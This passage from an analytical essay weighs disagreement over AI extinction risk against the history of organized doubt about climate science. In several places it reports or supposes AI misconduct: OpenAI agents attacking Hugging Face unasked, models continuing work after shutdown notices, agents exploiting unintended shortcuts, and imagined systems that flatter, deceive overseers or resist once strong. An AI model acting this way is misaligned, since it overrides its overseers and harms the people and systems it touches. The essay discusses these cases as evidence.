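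Part of the reason is that a consistent skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising her estimate to 1 percent, or it would already be higher. If she thinks an alarming result is very unlikely, its absence will barely change her estimate. So the lack of a question likely to settle the disagreement doesn't show that skeptics are closed-minded. They could still change their minds dramatically if something they now consider very improbable happened.

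The Hugging Face incident of 2026 is closer to the kind of demonstration skeptics wanted than anything available in 2023, but it didn't show that the agents could copy themselves elsewhere and survive attempts to shut them down. Ordinary progress in AI had much less effect on skeptics' estimates of the risk. The median skeptic's estimate was 0.12 percent whether or not AI passed a test of its coding ability, so impressive new models are unlikely to convince skeptics.

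Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work. But they gave Rosenberg and colleagues very different dates for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups disagreed less about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, to at least one of a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a large fall in human well-being. Many skeptics also considered their own estimates worryingly high. One commented that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

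Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast AI will go from matching people to having power over them, and how well society will respond in the meantime. The exact meaning of "catastrophe" matters less. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of people within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were still 32 percent and 1 percent.

### Engineers and philosophers

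These forecasts reflect different views about what counts as evidence. Field quotes the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts an engineering approach to AI safety with a philosophical one. People who take the engineering approach start with existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or minor ones that will probably get worse. Those who take the philosophical approach start with very advanced systems. They are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible for today's AI, and to reason about advanced systems without knowing many of the details.

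Suppose developers train a chatbot on users' ratings and it learns to flatter them. An engineer would measure the flattery, try a different training method and measure again. A philosopher might ask what a far more capable system would do if its training rewarded it for winning approval, and conclude that it would deceive the people overseeing it. The engineer's results are easier to check, but they may come too late if the dangerous behavior appears only in systems that are already hard to control. The philosopher may anticipate that danger, or may spend years on one that never arises because real systems differ from the imagined one.

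Both approaches have led to mistakes. The Asilomar panel of 2009 saw no urgency shortly before machine perception began to work, and thought experiments about machines that take instructions absurdly literally now look dated. Neither example settles what would happen with a superintelligence, but both give people reason to check their preferred method against the other.

Participants in the adversarial collaboration were similarly divided. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while one skeptic objected to "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence". The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The concerned group feared that people would be in the mammals' position once AI was much more capable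 than humans. Both groups were arguing from history, so they also disagreed about which past events AI resembles.

Disagreement about causes and evidence is easy to mistake for disagreement about values. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates each side's definitions, facts, causal claims and moral premises. It notes that the two sides remain divided even though both want AI to benefit humanity and want to avoid a catastrophe. A moral appeal is unlikely to help much when people share those aims. Identifying the causal claim they disagree about would be more useful.

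### The skeptics' motives

Yampolskiy gives a less flattering explanation of why people doubt the risk. He lists ignorance of the literature, the wrong kind of expertise, conflicts of interest and several psychological biases as causes, though he insists that skeptics are smart and ethical people. He doesn't test whether these factors cause the skepticism.

He compares AI researchers to an expert on cement, who isn't necessarily an expert on where to put emergency exits. The comparison works for questions about controlling advanced AI. It works less well for claim 1, because whether current methods will lead to AGI is partly a question about the methods themselves, which AI researchers do have expertise in. The safety researchers in Field's sample knew slightly less about technical machine learning concepts than the other respondents did. Few people know enough about both machine learning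 and safety to judge the whole threat model well.

According to the conflict-of-interest argument, people whose careers, reputations and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that AI may be unsafe. If that were the main cause of the disagreement, people in industry should be much more dismissive of the risk than academics. In the survey, they were slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated (3.57 compared with 3.27), but less inclined to say that safety work wastes time (1.86 compared with 2.29). Only 14 people from industry seem to have answered, so both differences could be due to chance. Academics are also an imperfect comparison because they too depend on funding for AI. Companies' efforts to influence regulation are a separate matter, since a company can lobby against rules whatever its researchers believe.

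Optimism bias, the tendency to think that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to others, seems a poor explanation for skepticism about AI risk. It can explain why a smoker expects to escape cancer, but human extinction would kill everyone. Skeptics may still be influenced by a more general form of wishful thinking. Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes, surely affects skeptics, but it affects worried people in the same way.

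Yampolskiy also quotes Baum's suggestion that superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth, because it is hard to feel capable when a computer may soon replace you. In 1950, Turing suspected something similar of intellectuals. This is plausible for people who have built their identity on being clever, but nobody seems to have tested it on AI researchers. It also doesn't explain why safety researchers take the risk seriously, since they presumably value their intelligence as much as anyone.

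Researchers who remember the AI winters may doubt new predictions because they learned that confident predictions about AI tend to fail. They may also discourage talk of superintelligence, whether or not it is true, because they fear it will lead to another cycle of hype and funding cuts. But few of today's researchers can remember the 1980s. The median interviewee in Gates's project was about 30, and age made little difference to when people expected AGI. If the winters still influence these younger researchers, it is through what older colleagues taught them.

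### The worried side's motives

All of these explanations can also be applied to researchers who warn about the risk. A safety researcher's salary depends on there being a danger. Warning about the end of humanity can bring attention and influence. Working to prevent it can give people a strong sense of purpose, so learning that the risk is low could threaten their self-worth, just as superintelligence is supposed to threaten the skeptics'. The evidence that these motives affect their beliefs is as weak as it is for the skeptics.

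The evidence for self-selection is better, and self-selection affects research on the disagreement as well as the safety field itself. ERA funded Field's survey and supplied most of its safety researchers. Open Philanthropy, which has funded a lot of AI safety work, paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. The concerned participants therefore came largely from one social network. This doesn't mean that either study is wrong. The collaboration mainly found that skeptics heard the best arguments and remained unconvinced, which a funder worried about AI risk would not have hoped for.

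Social networks may matter a great deal on both sides. Of the events before 2030 that participants considered, the most informative for the median member of each group was a change of mind by people like themselves, meaning respected alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that such a change would mean surprising new evidence had appeared, but they can't rule out that participants would simply defer to these people.

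Deferring to well-informed colleagues is often sensible, but a group whose members all wait for each other to change their minds can keep a mistaken belief for a long time. Outsiders may also overestimate how much evidence the group's agreement provides. If ten people adopted their view because they trust the same colleague, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that colleague's opinion. One skeptic accused the concerned team of spending too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity", and a concerned participant could have asked how many superforecasters had reached their low estimates independently.

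Personality may also play a part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* mentions that the skeptics spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, so they may be more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the study guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. However, most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who have a record of careful forecasting, and the organizers had given the skeptics extra reading. With eleven people in each group, there is no way to separate the effect of personality from that of how the organizers recruited them.

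### When a motive matters

Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't show that it is false. A researcher may doubt the intelligence explosion because she dislikes regulation, and still be right that research has diminishing returns. Anyone who can examine her argument directly should do that and ignore her motives.

Most people can't judge the technical arguments about AI, so they rely partly on what researchers tell them. Researchers' motives therefore matter, because how much people should rely on a researcher's claim depends on whether the researcher would have said something different if the truth were different.

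Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A disinterested researcher is right 90 percent of the time in either case, so either verdict from her has a 90 percent chance of being true. Another researcher owns shares in the company. He calls the technology safe 99 percent of the time when it is safe, but also 80 percent of the time when it is dangerous. If he says it is safe, the chance that he is right is $0.99/(0.99 + 0.80)$, or about 55 percent, which is only slightly above the initial 50 percent. But if he says it is dangerous, the chance is $0.20/(0.20 + 0.01)$, or about 95 percent. His warning is stronger evidence than the disinterested researcher's because he had a financial reason not to give it. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a safety researcher who reports that a feared danger has turned out to be small.

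Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known examples of researchers who seem to have spoken against their interests. Both spent decades developing neural networks and began warning publicly about catastrophe in 2023. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely. He said he had expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to become smarter than people, but no longer thought so. Both men understand the technology and had reason to hope their life's work was safe, so their change of mind deserves more weight than a warning from someone who has always been worried.

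Hinton and Bengio's change of mind still has limits as evidence. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for the same line of research, saw the same progress and remained a skeptic, so citing only the two who changed their minds is selective. Their warnings were also not entirely against their interests, because both men were famous and secure enough to survive unpopularity, and the warnings made them more famous. Hinton's stated reason mainly concerned timing, so it supports claim 1 much more than the claim that a superintelligence would escape control.

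## How doubt about climate science delayed policy

Journalists and researchers have obtained thousands of pages of the oil industry's own documents, so people who judge claims about climate by the speaker's motives can often check what the speaker really believed, which in other disputes they usually have to guess. The documents leave little doubt that companies and their allies organized some of the skepticism about climate science. They are much weaker evidence of how far this skepticism delayed policy, since governments had other reasons to do little.

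### From tobacco to climate

In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that doubt was the company's product. The industry could delay regulation without showing that smoking was safe, as long as smokers and legislators thought that scientists still disagreed.

Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate skeptics, links ExxonMobil's public messages to this strategy. The site draws on *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the strategy from tobacco to several later disputes. Some people took part in more than one of these disputes. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds distribute research money and co-founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which later questioned climate science.

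Oreskes and Conway think political conviction was the main motive of Seitz and his colleagues, who had worked on weapons during the Cold War and saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. If so, the people who spread the doubt were not all cynics, even when the companies paying for it had a plain financial motive.

### The Global Climate Coalition

Climate change became a major political issue in the United States in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen testified to Congress and governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the science. A year later, the National Association of Manufacturers founded the Global Climate Coalition. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs the coalition's history from tax records, testimony, press reports and interviews. Companies had just seen governments impose mandatory cuts in ozone-depleting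 chemicals and wanted to prevent similar cuts for carbon dioxide.

The coalition began with 16 organizations and had 79 two years later. On average, electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45 percent of its members, and oil and gas organizations about 15 percent. From 1990 the coalition argued mainly that the science was uncertain, that cutting emissions would hurt the economy, and that developing countries had to take part.

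Only one of the Global Climate Coalition's arguments against emissions cuts was doubt about climate science. Just before the IPCC presented its 1992 assessment, the coalition held a press conference at which two well-known critics said there was essentially no scientific evidence for global warming. The coalition also argued that cuts would harm the economy. A study it commissioned in 1989 estimated that cutting emissions by 20 percent by 2000 would raise power costs by 20 percent for industry and 15 percent for households. Brulle considers such studies misleading because they exaggerated the costs and played down the benefits. At the 1992 Rio conference, the coalition asked that developing countries cut emissions at the same time as rich ones, which the developing countries were never going to accept.

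### What ExxonMobil's scientists projected

Exxon had its own climate scientists from the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected all 16 known temperature projections that these scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. The scientists produced 12 of them with their own models, usually together with academics, and took the rest from other researchers.

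Supran and colleagues then compared the projections with the warming that followed, up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if its difference from the observed trend was within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections (63 percent) passed. When they counted each graph or table once, 10 of the 12 (83 percent) passed. The average projected warming was 0.20°C a decade, about the same as in independent projections of the period.

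A projection with wide error bars passes this test more easily. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming the temperature would stay the same. Exxon's own models averaged 72 percent. Hansen's 1988 projections scored between 38 and 66 percent, depending on the scenario. The oldest projection that Exxon's staff reported, from 1977, predicted too much warming and scored 22 percent.

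An accurate projection may still have been uncertain when it was made. Exxon wrote in an internal document in 1982 that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the Earth was warming, and that scientists would probably not detect a trend before 1995. This was honest and roughly right. The company's later public statements are harder to defend. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that the science was too poorly understood for reasonable predictions, although Exxon's scientists had been reporting such predictions for more than twenty years. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, still spoke of uncertainty about the principal drivers of climate change.

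### What the company told the public

Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared ExxonMobil's private and public statements in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They recorded whether each of 187 documents accepted that climate change is real and caused by people. Among those that took a position, 80 percent of the internal documents and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers accepted this. Only 12 percent of the editorial-style advertisements in the New York Times did so, and 81 percent expressed doubt.

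Supran and Oreskes tried not to penalize reasonable doubt. They excused documents from 1990 or earlier that questioned whether the world was warming, and documents from 1995 or earlier that questioned the human role. By their account, the IPCC first reached each conclusion in those years. The cutoffs are generous to ExxonMobil, because many scientists had been convinced sooner.

ExxonMobil vice president Vijay Swarup objected that the study covered less than 3 percent of the available advertisements and blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil. The second objection is more serious because the two companies merged only in 1999, so what Exxon's scientists wrote in 1982 doesn't show what Mobil believed when it placed an advertisement in 1993.

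In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) say that most of the other advertisements had nothing to do with climate. They also examined 1,448 advertisements and concluded that Exxon and Mobil had each misled the public before the merger. They cite a 1983 Mobil report that described the possible warming, noted considerable scientific uncertainty, and warned that urgent national concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. This answers much of the objection, since Mobil evidently knew about the mainstream science. But the evidence against Exxon remains stronger because Exxon had modeled the warming itself, which is a little different from knowing that scientists are worried.

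Both sides have a stake in the dispute. ExxonMobil paid for a critical review of the 2017 study and used the review to defend itself. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped fund the study, and Supran and Oreskes have both given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. The documents are public, so readers can check them without trusting either side.

### The 1998 plan

The clearest evidence of organized doubt is a draft plan from April 1998, four months after governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions. Thirteen people, including staff from Exxon, Chevron, an electric utility and several conservative groups, had met to plan a campaign against the treaty. Walker sent them the draft, *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (1998), on behalf of the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main trade association. Supran told the Senate Budget Committee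 that tobacco companies had funded some of the groups involved.

The planners defined "victory" as the point when average citizens recognized uncertainties in climate science and media coverage reflected "balance". They wanted to recruit and train five scientists new to the public debate, supply materials to schools, and set up a $5 million data center as an alternative to the IPCC. In a survey they had seen, 58 percent of 1,100 "informed Americans" said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists doubted the evidence for human-caused climate change.

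The planners decided what the public should conclude before they found scientists to say it. That is the main reason to call this doubt organized, even if every scientist they hoped to recruit was sincere. However, the draft names only potential funders, and Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan* records that it leaked that same month. The draft is therefore poor evidence that the planners achieved what they wanted, though it is excellent evidence of what that was.

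The industry insiders who wrote the 1998 draft complained that industry had "ceded the science" and argued mainly about cost. Brulle, however, found that the Global Climate Coalition had disputed the science from 1989. Supran's testimony supports Brulle, quoting a 1991 strategy of coal companies and utilities: "Reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". The drafters were asking for money, so they had a reason to make earlier efforts look small. But they were also insiders, and their complaint suggests that attacks on the science had been neither industry's main argument nor very successful up to Kyoto.

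### Balanced news and measured agreement

Journalists unintentionally helped the skeptics. Reporters commonly give both sides of a dispute similar space, which is misleading when the evidence clearly favors one side. Jules and Maxwell Boykoff studied how four leading US newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. According to ScienceBlog's summary of their work, 78 percent of articles gave "balanced" coverage of what to do about it, with proposals ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory.

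The 78 percent is weak evidence of bias. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) points out that the study mixes what the science shows with what people should do. Scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but whether a government should respond with a tax or voluntary targets is a political question on which readers should hear several views. Coverage of the cause of warming is better evidence. On US television, about 70 percent of news segments from 1995 to 2004 balanced human causes against natural ones, when few climate scientists thought the question was open.

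To show that such coverage was misleading, researchers had to measure how much scientists agreed. According to *Media Influences*, an encyclopedia entry on press coverage, none of the 928 papers in Oreskes's well-known 2004 count explicitly disagreed that people are causing climate change. A paper can avoid disagreeing without endorsing the claim, so later researchers counted endorsements too. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues found that about 97 percent of the papers taking a position agreed that people were causing global warming, and in 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues put agreement above 99 percent.

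About two thirds of the abstracts in Cook's sample took no position on whether humans are causing global warming, and skeptics raised this as an objection. But scientists seldom restate what their readers already accept, just as a paper on vaccines seldom argues that germs cause disease. The scientists' agreement is good evidence of human-caused warming because they had tested that conclusion against temperature records, physics and competing explanations such as changes in the sun.

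### Honest doubt

The physicist Richard Muller, of the University of California, Berkeley, had serious doubts about those temperature records. He worried, for instance, that growing cities and badly placed weather stations had made the world look warmer than it was. He founded the Berkeley Earth project to reanalyze the data, partly with money from a foundation linked to Charles Koch, whose company has large fossil fuel interests. In 2012 Muller announced that the warming was real and that people had caused almost all of it.

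Muller's doubts concerned problems that data could resolve, and he published his results when they contradicted those doubts. Other climate scientists could fairly complain that they had already dealt with most of his concerns, but his work gave people who distrusted those scientists a reason to believe them. The 1998 plan included no comparable way to find out whether its position was wrong. It proposed to measure progress by opinion surveys, press coverage and the number of schoolteachers reached.

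An honest statement of doubt can become misleading as evidence accumulates. In 1983 Mobil's staff were right to write of considerable uncertainty, as Supran and Oreskes acknowledge. A company that said the same about the cause of warming twenty years later was ignoring what scientists had learned since. But the date alone doesn't establish anyone's motive, because some people are slow to change their minds.

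Organized doubt may also have affected climate scientists. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues argued in 2015 that contrarian claims had "seeped" into scientists' language and made them too cautious. Their main example was the slower surface warming after 1998. Contrarians called it a "pause", and climate scientists adopted the word and wrote papers about the slowdown, although the long-term warming trend hadn't stopped. The argument is plausible because people who expect an attack choose their words carefully. But scientists also had good reasons to study why warming varies from decade to decade, and nobody can observe what they would have written without the pressure.

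### Arguments for waiting

People can also oppose action without disputing the science. The Grantham Research Institute's *Climate change denial* counts three claims as denial: that the climate isn't changing, that people aren't responsible, and that the effects will be minor. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) describes twelve arguments people use to justify doing little about climate change while accepting that it is happening. It sorts them into four strategies, according to which question the speaker answers "no" to.

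| Question | Strategy | Arguments | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Redirect responsibility | Individualism, whataboutism, the "free rider" excuse | The politician Nigel Farage objected to closing British smelters and steelworks when Britain produces 1.8 percent of the world's carbon dioxide |
| Are transformative changes necessary? | Push non-transformative solutions | Technological optimism, fossil fuel solutionism, "all talk, little action", "no sticks, just carrots" | A British minister said that electric planes were on the horizon |
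| Is it desirable to act, given the costs? | Emphasize the downsides | Appeal to social justice, appeal to well-being, policy perfectionism | A Massachusetts oil lobbyist warned of starvation if fossil fuel use ended tomorrow |
| Is it still possible? | Surrender | "Change is impossible", doomism | A New Yorker article argued that people should admit they can't prevent the climate apocalypse |

Many of these arguments are partly true. Farage's figure may be accurate, and Britain can't stop global warming alone. But suppose fifty countries each produced 2 percent of the world's emissions. Each could truthfully say that its own share hardly mattered, and if they all did nothing for that reason, emissions wouldn't fall.

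Facts can settle some cases. Another British minister said that a tax on flights would "hammer hard-working families", but Lamb and colleagues reply that it would be one of the most progressive green taxes on consumption, falling mainly on richer people. Other cases depend on values or forecasts. Germany's economics minister defended a low carbon price by saying that the government was also responsible for social peace. He may have been avoiding a fight, or he may have been right that the public would stop supporting climate policy if the price were higher.

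Lamb and co-authors drew up their first list of the arguments in *How 'discourses of delay' are used to slow climate action* (2020) from their own expertise, then refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news from four countries. They didn't measure how often people use the arguments or whether the arguments delay climate action. They also note that it isn't always clear whether someone who makes such an argument wants delay.

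Pflieger and De Pryck (2023), in *Contextualizing discourses of climate delay*, think the main weakness of Lamb and colleagues' typology is that it ignores who is speaking. Praise for new technology can be an excuse when it comes from an oil-producing country and part of a serious plan when it comes from a country that is cutting its emissions. They also fear that people will use the term "delay" to dismiss any criticism of a climate policy, including a poor community's complaint that the policy is unfair. Lamb and Mattila (2025) later took up the question of motive in *Intent in climate delay discourses*.

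Another critic, who had worked with three of the co-authors, applied the typology to climate advocates. Demanding transformative change can cause delay if it crowds out smaller measures that are ready now, and avoiding a ton of emissions early is worth more than avoiding it later. Dismissing emissions targets as empty talk can also cause delay, because investors and voters can hold a government to a target once it exists. If people who want action can cause delay by accident, an argument's effects are a poor guide to the motives behind it.

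### How much delay the doubt caused

Brulle told Grist, in *How the Global Climate Coalition derailed climate action*, that the coalition achieved "enormous success" on between $500,000 and $2 million a year. Its tax filings show total spending of $8.3 million between 1994 and 2001. Members also lobbied with their own money, but this is still a small sum for changing the energy policy of the world's largest economy. Either the campaign was extraordinarily effective or Congress already favored what it was pushing for. The coalition took credit for weakening energy legislation in 1991, but its own claims don't settle the question, because it depended on its members and had a strong reason to tell them it was winning.

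The most important American vote of the period suggests that cost and fairness mattered more than doubt about the science. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or exempt developing countries. These objections were two of the coalition's three arguments, and a senator could hold both without questioning global warming. The vote came nine months before the oil industry's plan to attack the science more vigorously. Industry lobbying may well have influenced the vote, but lobbying is a separate cause from scientific doubt, and histories of climate denial often treat them as one. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) describes corporate lobbies blocking limits on industrial output around the world, which they can do while fully accepting the science.

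Free riding would have slowed policy even if everyone had believed the scientists. Suppose that a cut in emissions costs a country $100 billion and prevents $500 billion of damage worldwide. A small country that would suffer 2 percent of the damage gains only $10 billion, so if it considers only its own interests, it won't make the cut even when it is certain about the science. A large country that would suffer 25 percent of the damage gains $125 billion if the science is right, so it should make the cut whenever it is more than 80 percent sure. A campaign that lowered its confidence from 95 to 60 percent would reduce the expected gain from about $119 billion to $75 billion, less than the cost of the cut, and reverse the decision.

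Real governments are less calculating, and they sign treaties to get around this problem. But the example suggests that doubt matters most in a large country where the decision is close. The United States, where the campaigns were strongest, may have been such a country. American doubt could also affect other countries, since a government that wanted to wait could point out that the United States wasn't acting either.

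Some countries with little organized denial did somewhat better than the United States at cutting emissions, but not by enough to suggest that denial was the main cause of delay. By the early 2020s the European Union's emissions were about a third lower than in 1990, while US emissions were only slightly lower. Denial can account for only some of this difference, because part of the European decline came from the collapse of old industries in the former communist countries, and Europe also had higher fuel taxes and less oil of its own.

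Elsewhere, acceptance of the science did not lead to rapid cuts. Norway introduced a carbon tax in 1991 but remains one of Europe's largest oil and gas producers. Germany's main parties accept the science, yet a 2020 law allows coal power until 2038. China's government takes part in the IPCC and has accepted its findings, but the country's emissions more than tripled between 1990 and 2020 as its coal-based economy grew. These countries had jobs, exports and power stations that depended on fossil fuels, and no climate treaty could force them to change quickly.

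Comparing countries can't isolate the effect of doubt, because no two countries differ only in how much organized denial they have. It also can't show how many years skepticism delayed policy. A better estimate might come from comparing legislators within one country, to see whether those whose voters saw more of the denial campaigns later voted differently from otherwise similar colleagues. That method would still miss bills that nobody introduced because they seemed hopeless.

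Organized doubt probably weakened and delayed American policy, though other obstacles would have caused long delays anyway. Even a limited effect could have done a lot of harm, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Climate Deception Dossiers* (2015) reports that half of all industrial carbon emissions occurred after 1988, the year Hansen testified.

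## Whether the comparison with climate skepticism holds

If doubt about climate science delayed policy, doubt about AI risk might do the same. Yampolskiy argues that AI risk skepticism could damage civilization in the long run by leading people to question whether intelligent systems need safeguards. He wants people to call out AI risk denial as they would call out denial in history, healthcare and biology. He also thinks AI may leave less room for error than climate change. He compares a gradual rise to superintelligence to a few degrees of warming over a century, and a very fast one, called a hard takeoff, to 100 degrees of warming in a week.

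Field makes the comparison in one sentence, writing that skepticism toward climate science has delayed policy and that skepticism about AI safety "could be catastrophic". He adds that undue alarm could also cause problems and missed opportunities.

Field cites only *Discourses of climate delay*, by Lamb and colleagues, to support the claim about delay. The choice is odd because the paper is about people who accept climate change but still argue for doing little. Lamb and colleagues call these arguments distinct from denial, though they say people often combine the two.

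Field's claim may still be right, since there is other evidence that organized doubt delayed American policy. But if much of the delay came from people who accepted the science, then people who accept the risk from AI may be a concern too, along with skeptics like LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. An executive who signs a statement about extinction and then says other companies should slow down first would resemble the people in the paper Field cites more than LeCun does.

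### The comparison as an argument

Doubting human-caused climate change is hard to defend today for several reasons. For AI risk skepticism to be equally hard to defend, most of the same things would have to be true of AI:

- (a) The relevant experts agree that the risk is real.
- (b) Observation and tested theory support them.
- (c) The doubters are mostly outside the field.
- (d) Doubt serves an industry.
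- (e) Waiting risks irreversible harm.

Premises (a) to (c) are reasons to think the doubters are wrong. Premise (d) helps explain why doubt might persist, and (e) is about the harm that doubt could do. The comparison could therefore fail on the first three and hold on the last two. In that case, AI skeptics might well be right, but following their advice would be very harmful if they were wrong.

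### Which experts count

Climate scientists are nearly unanimous that people are warming the planet, while AI researchers are divided about the size of the risk from AI. The best defense of premise (a) is that AI researchers come much closer to agreeing on a weaker claim, that the risk deserves serious attention. Someone who sees a 3 percent chance of human extinction surely accepts that the risk is real. Many skeptics accept this too. Taking "real" to mean only "not negligible" makes the premise easier to defend, but the comparison then applies only to the few people who think the risk is negligible.

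Yampolskiy defends premise (c) by saying that expertise in building AI is not expertise in its safety. Climate science provides a better example than his cement expert. In a 2009 survey by Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, 97 percent of climate scientists who actively published on climate change said that human activity was a significant cause of changing temperatures. Only 47 percent of economic geologists, who study deposits worth extracting, such as oil and metal ores, said the same. Knowing a great deal about where fossil fuels come from didn't make them experts on what burning those fuels does to the atmosphere.

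LeCun might be in the geologists' position, but expertise in building AI overlaps more with expertise in its risks than petroleum geology does with climate science. Understanding how training shapes a model helps an AI researcher somewhat in judging whether the model will pursue goals of its own, which is one of the questions in dispute, while knowing how oil forms is almost no help to a geologist in understanding how carbon dioxide absorbs heat.

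Another way to test premises (a) and (c) is to widen the group of experts and see whether they still agree. In the 2009 survey they mostly did, with 82 percent of all the earth scientists who replied blaming human activity. In Field's survey they didn't, since the few safety researchers firmly denied that catastrophic risks are overstated, while the academics leaned slightly towards thinking they are. If only safety researchers count as experts, both premises are true, but largely because people who doubt the danger rarely become safety researchers.

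Yampolskiy also writes that it is hard for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. If he were right, doubt about AI risk would be a sign of ignorance, as doubt about climate change often is. But the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project studied the arguments at length and remained unconvinced.

### What people can measure

The Ethics Centre contrasts AI with climate change, which people can observe with thermometers, satellites and ice cores. Yampolskiy concedes that nobody can observe a superintelligence.

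The strongest reply is that climate scientists also had to predict something nobody had seen. When the meteorologist Jule Charney and eight other scientists met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1979, no one had measured the climate of a world with twice as much carbon dioxide. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, started from the direct effect of doubling the gas, which is to trap about 4 extra watts of heat per square meter. Researchers had tested the methods behind this figure against laboratory measurements and, indirectly, against satellite data, so the group considered it accurate to within 25 percent.

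The group then worked out how the climate would respond. Warmer air holds more moisture, which traps more heat. The group looked for effects that might cancel this out, such as extra cloud, and found none strong enough. It used several computer models of the atmosphere to estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

The group could draw conclusions about an unprecedented climate because it could test parts of the calculation separately. People can test parts of the AI argument too. Agents find shortcuts their designers didn't intend, some models have kept working after being told they would be shut down, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. These observations make the threat models more believable than they were when Yampolskiy wrote in 2021.

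But AI researchers have no equivalent of the second half of Charney's calculation. METR's time horizon is a little like a measurement of carbon dioxide in the air, since both show an increase. To complete the comparison, researchers would need a tested way to calculate how much more often a system will resist correction when its time horizon doubles. They don't know whether resistance would increase at all, and the effect may depend so much on the system's training that no single answer exists. Premise (b) is therefore the weakest part of the comparison.

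### Who benefits from doubt

Yampolskiy notes that oil companies dismissed the public's concerns about climate change "despite knowing better", and that people who profit from AI have a similar reason to dismiss concerns about their products. But the heads of several leading AI companies, unlike the oil companies, have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Ethics Centre thinks these warnings deserve a lot of weight because they come from the people building the technology.

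The best defense of premise (d) is that a company can benefit from doubt about a danger without denying the danger itself. Its executives can warn about extinction while its lobbyists tell legislators that the evidence is too uncertain to justify a particular law. Finding out whether AI companies have done this would require examining their record.

Doubt promoted by a company could still be correct, because a company has a reason to deny a danger whether or not the danger exists. In the 1980s, American drivers reported that their Audis had suddenly accelerated by themselves. Audi blamed the drivers, which served its own interests. In 1989 US safety regulators concluded that most such incidents happened because drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Oil and tobacco companies are the famous examples of self-interested doubt partly because they turned out to be wrong.

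### What waiting could cost

Charney and colleagues worried that the oceans could delay the warming by decades by absorbing heat. By the time people noticed a change in the climate, the air might already contain enough carbon dioxide to make a much larger change inevitable.

Advanced AI could involve a similar delay between the danger and the warning. A system might behave well while it is weak and resist people only once it could win, so years of good behavior might not show that it is safe. Dahlgren's blog post *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, which argues for the likeness, compares the point at which AI begins to improve itself with the tipping points that climate scientists warn about. The possibility of a delayed warning is the best case for premise (e), and it doesn't require most researchers to agree that a catastrophe is likely.

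Delay has different effects in the two cases, though. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so each year of delay makes the problem worse by a roughly predictable amount. A year's delay in AI safety might make no difference if dangerous systems are forty years away, but it might be decisive if they are two years away. A company that still controls its model can also stop running it overnight, while nobody can remove a decade of emissions that quickly.

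Yampolskiy likens a hard takeoff to warming of 100 degrees in a week, which is about 170,000 times as fast as 3 degrees in a century. If a hard takeoff is coming, people must prepare beforehand, because they would have no time to respond. But many skeptics doubt that AI will improve that fast. Because the comparison is based on that speed, it illustrates how bad a hard takeoff could be but is not evidence that one is likely.

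### Climate science around 1980

Comparing AI skeptics with today's climate skeptics may be unfair, because climate scientists have had several more decades to collect evidence. The climate debate of the 1970s and early 1980s is arguably a better match, since people could not yet clearly see the warming.

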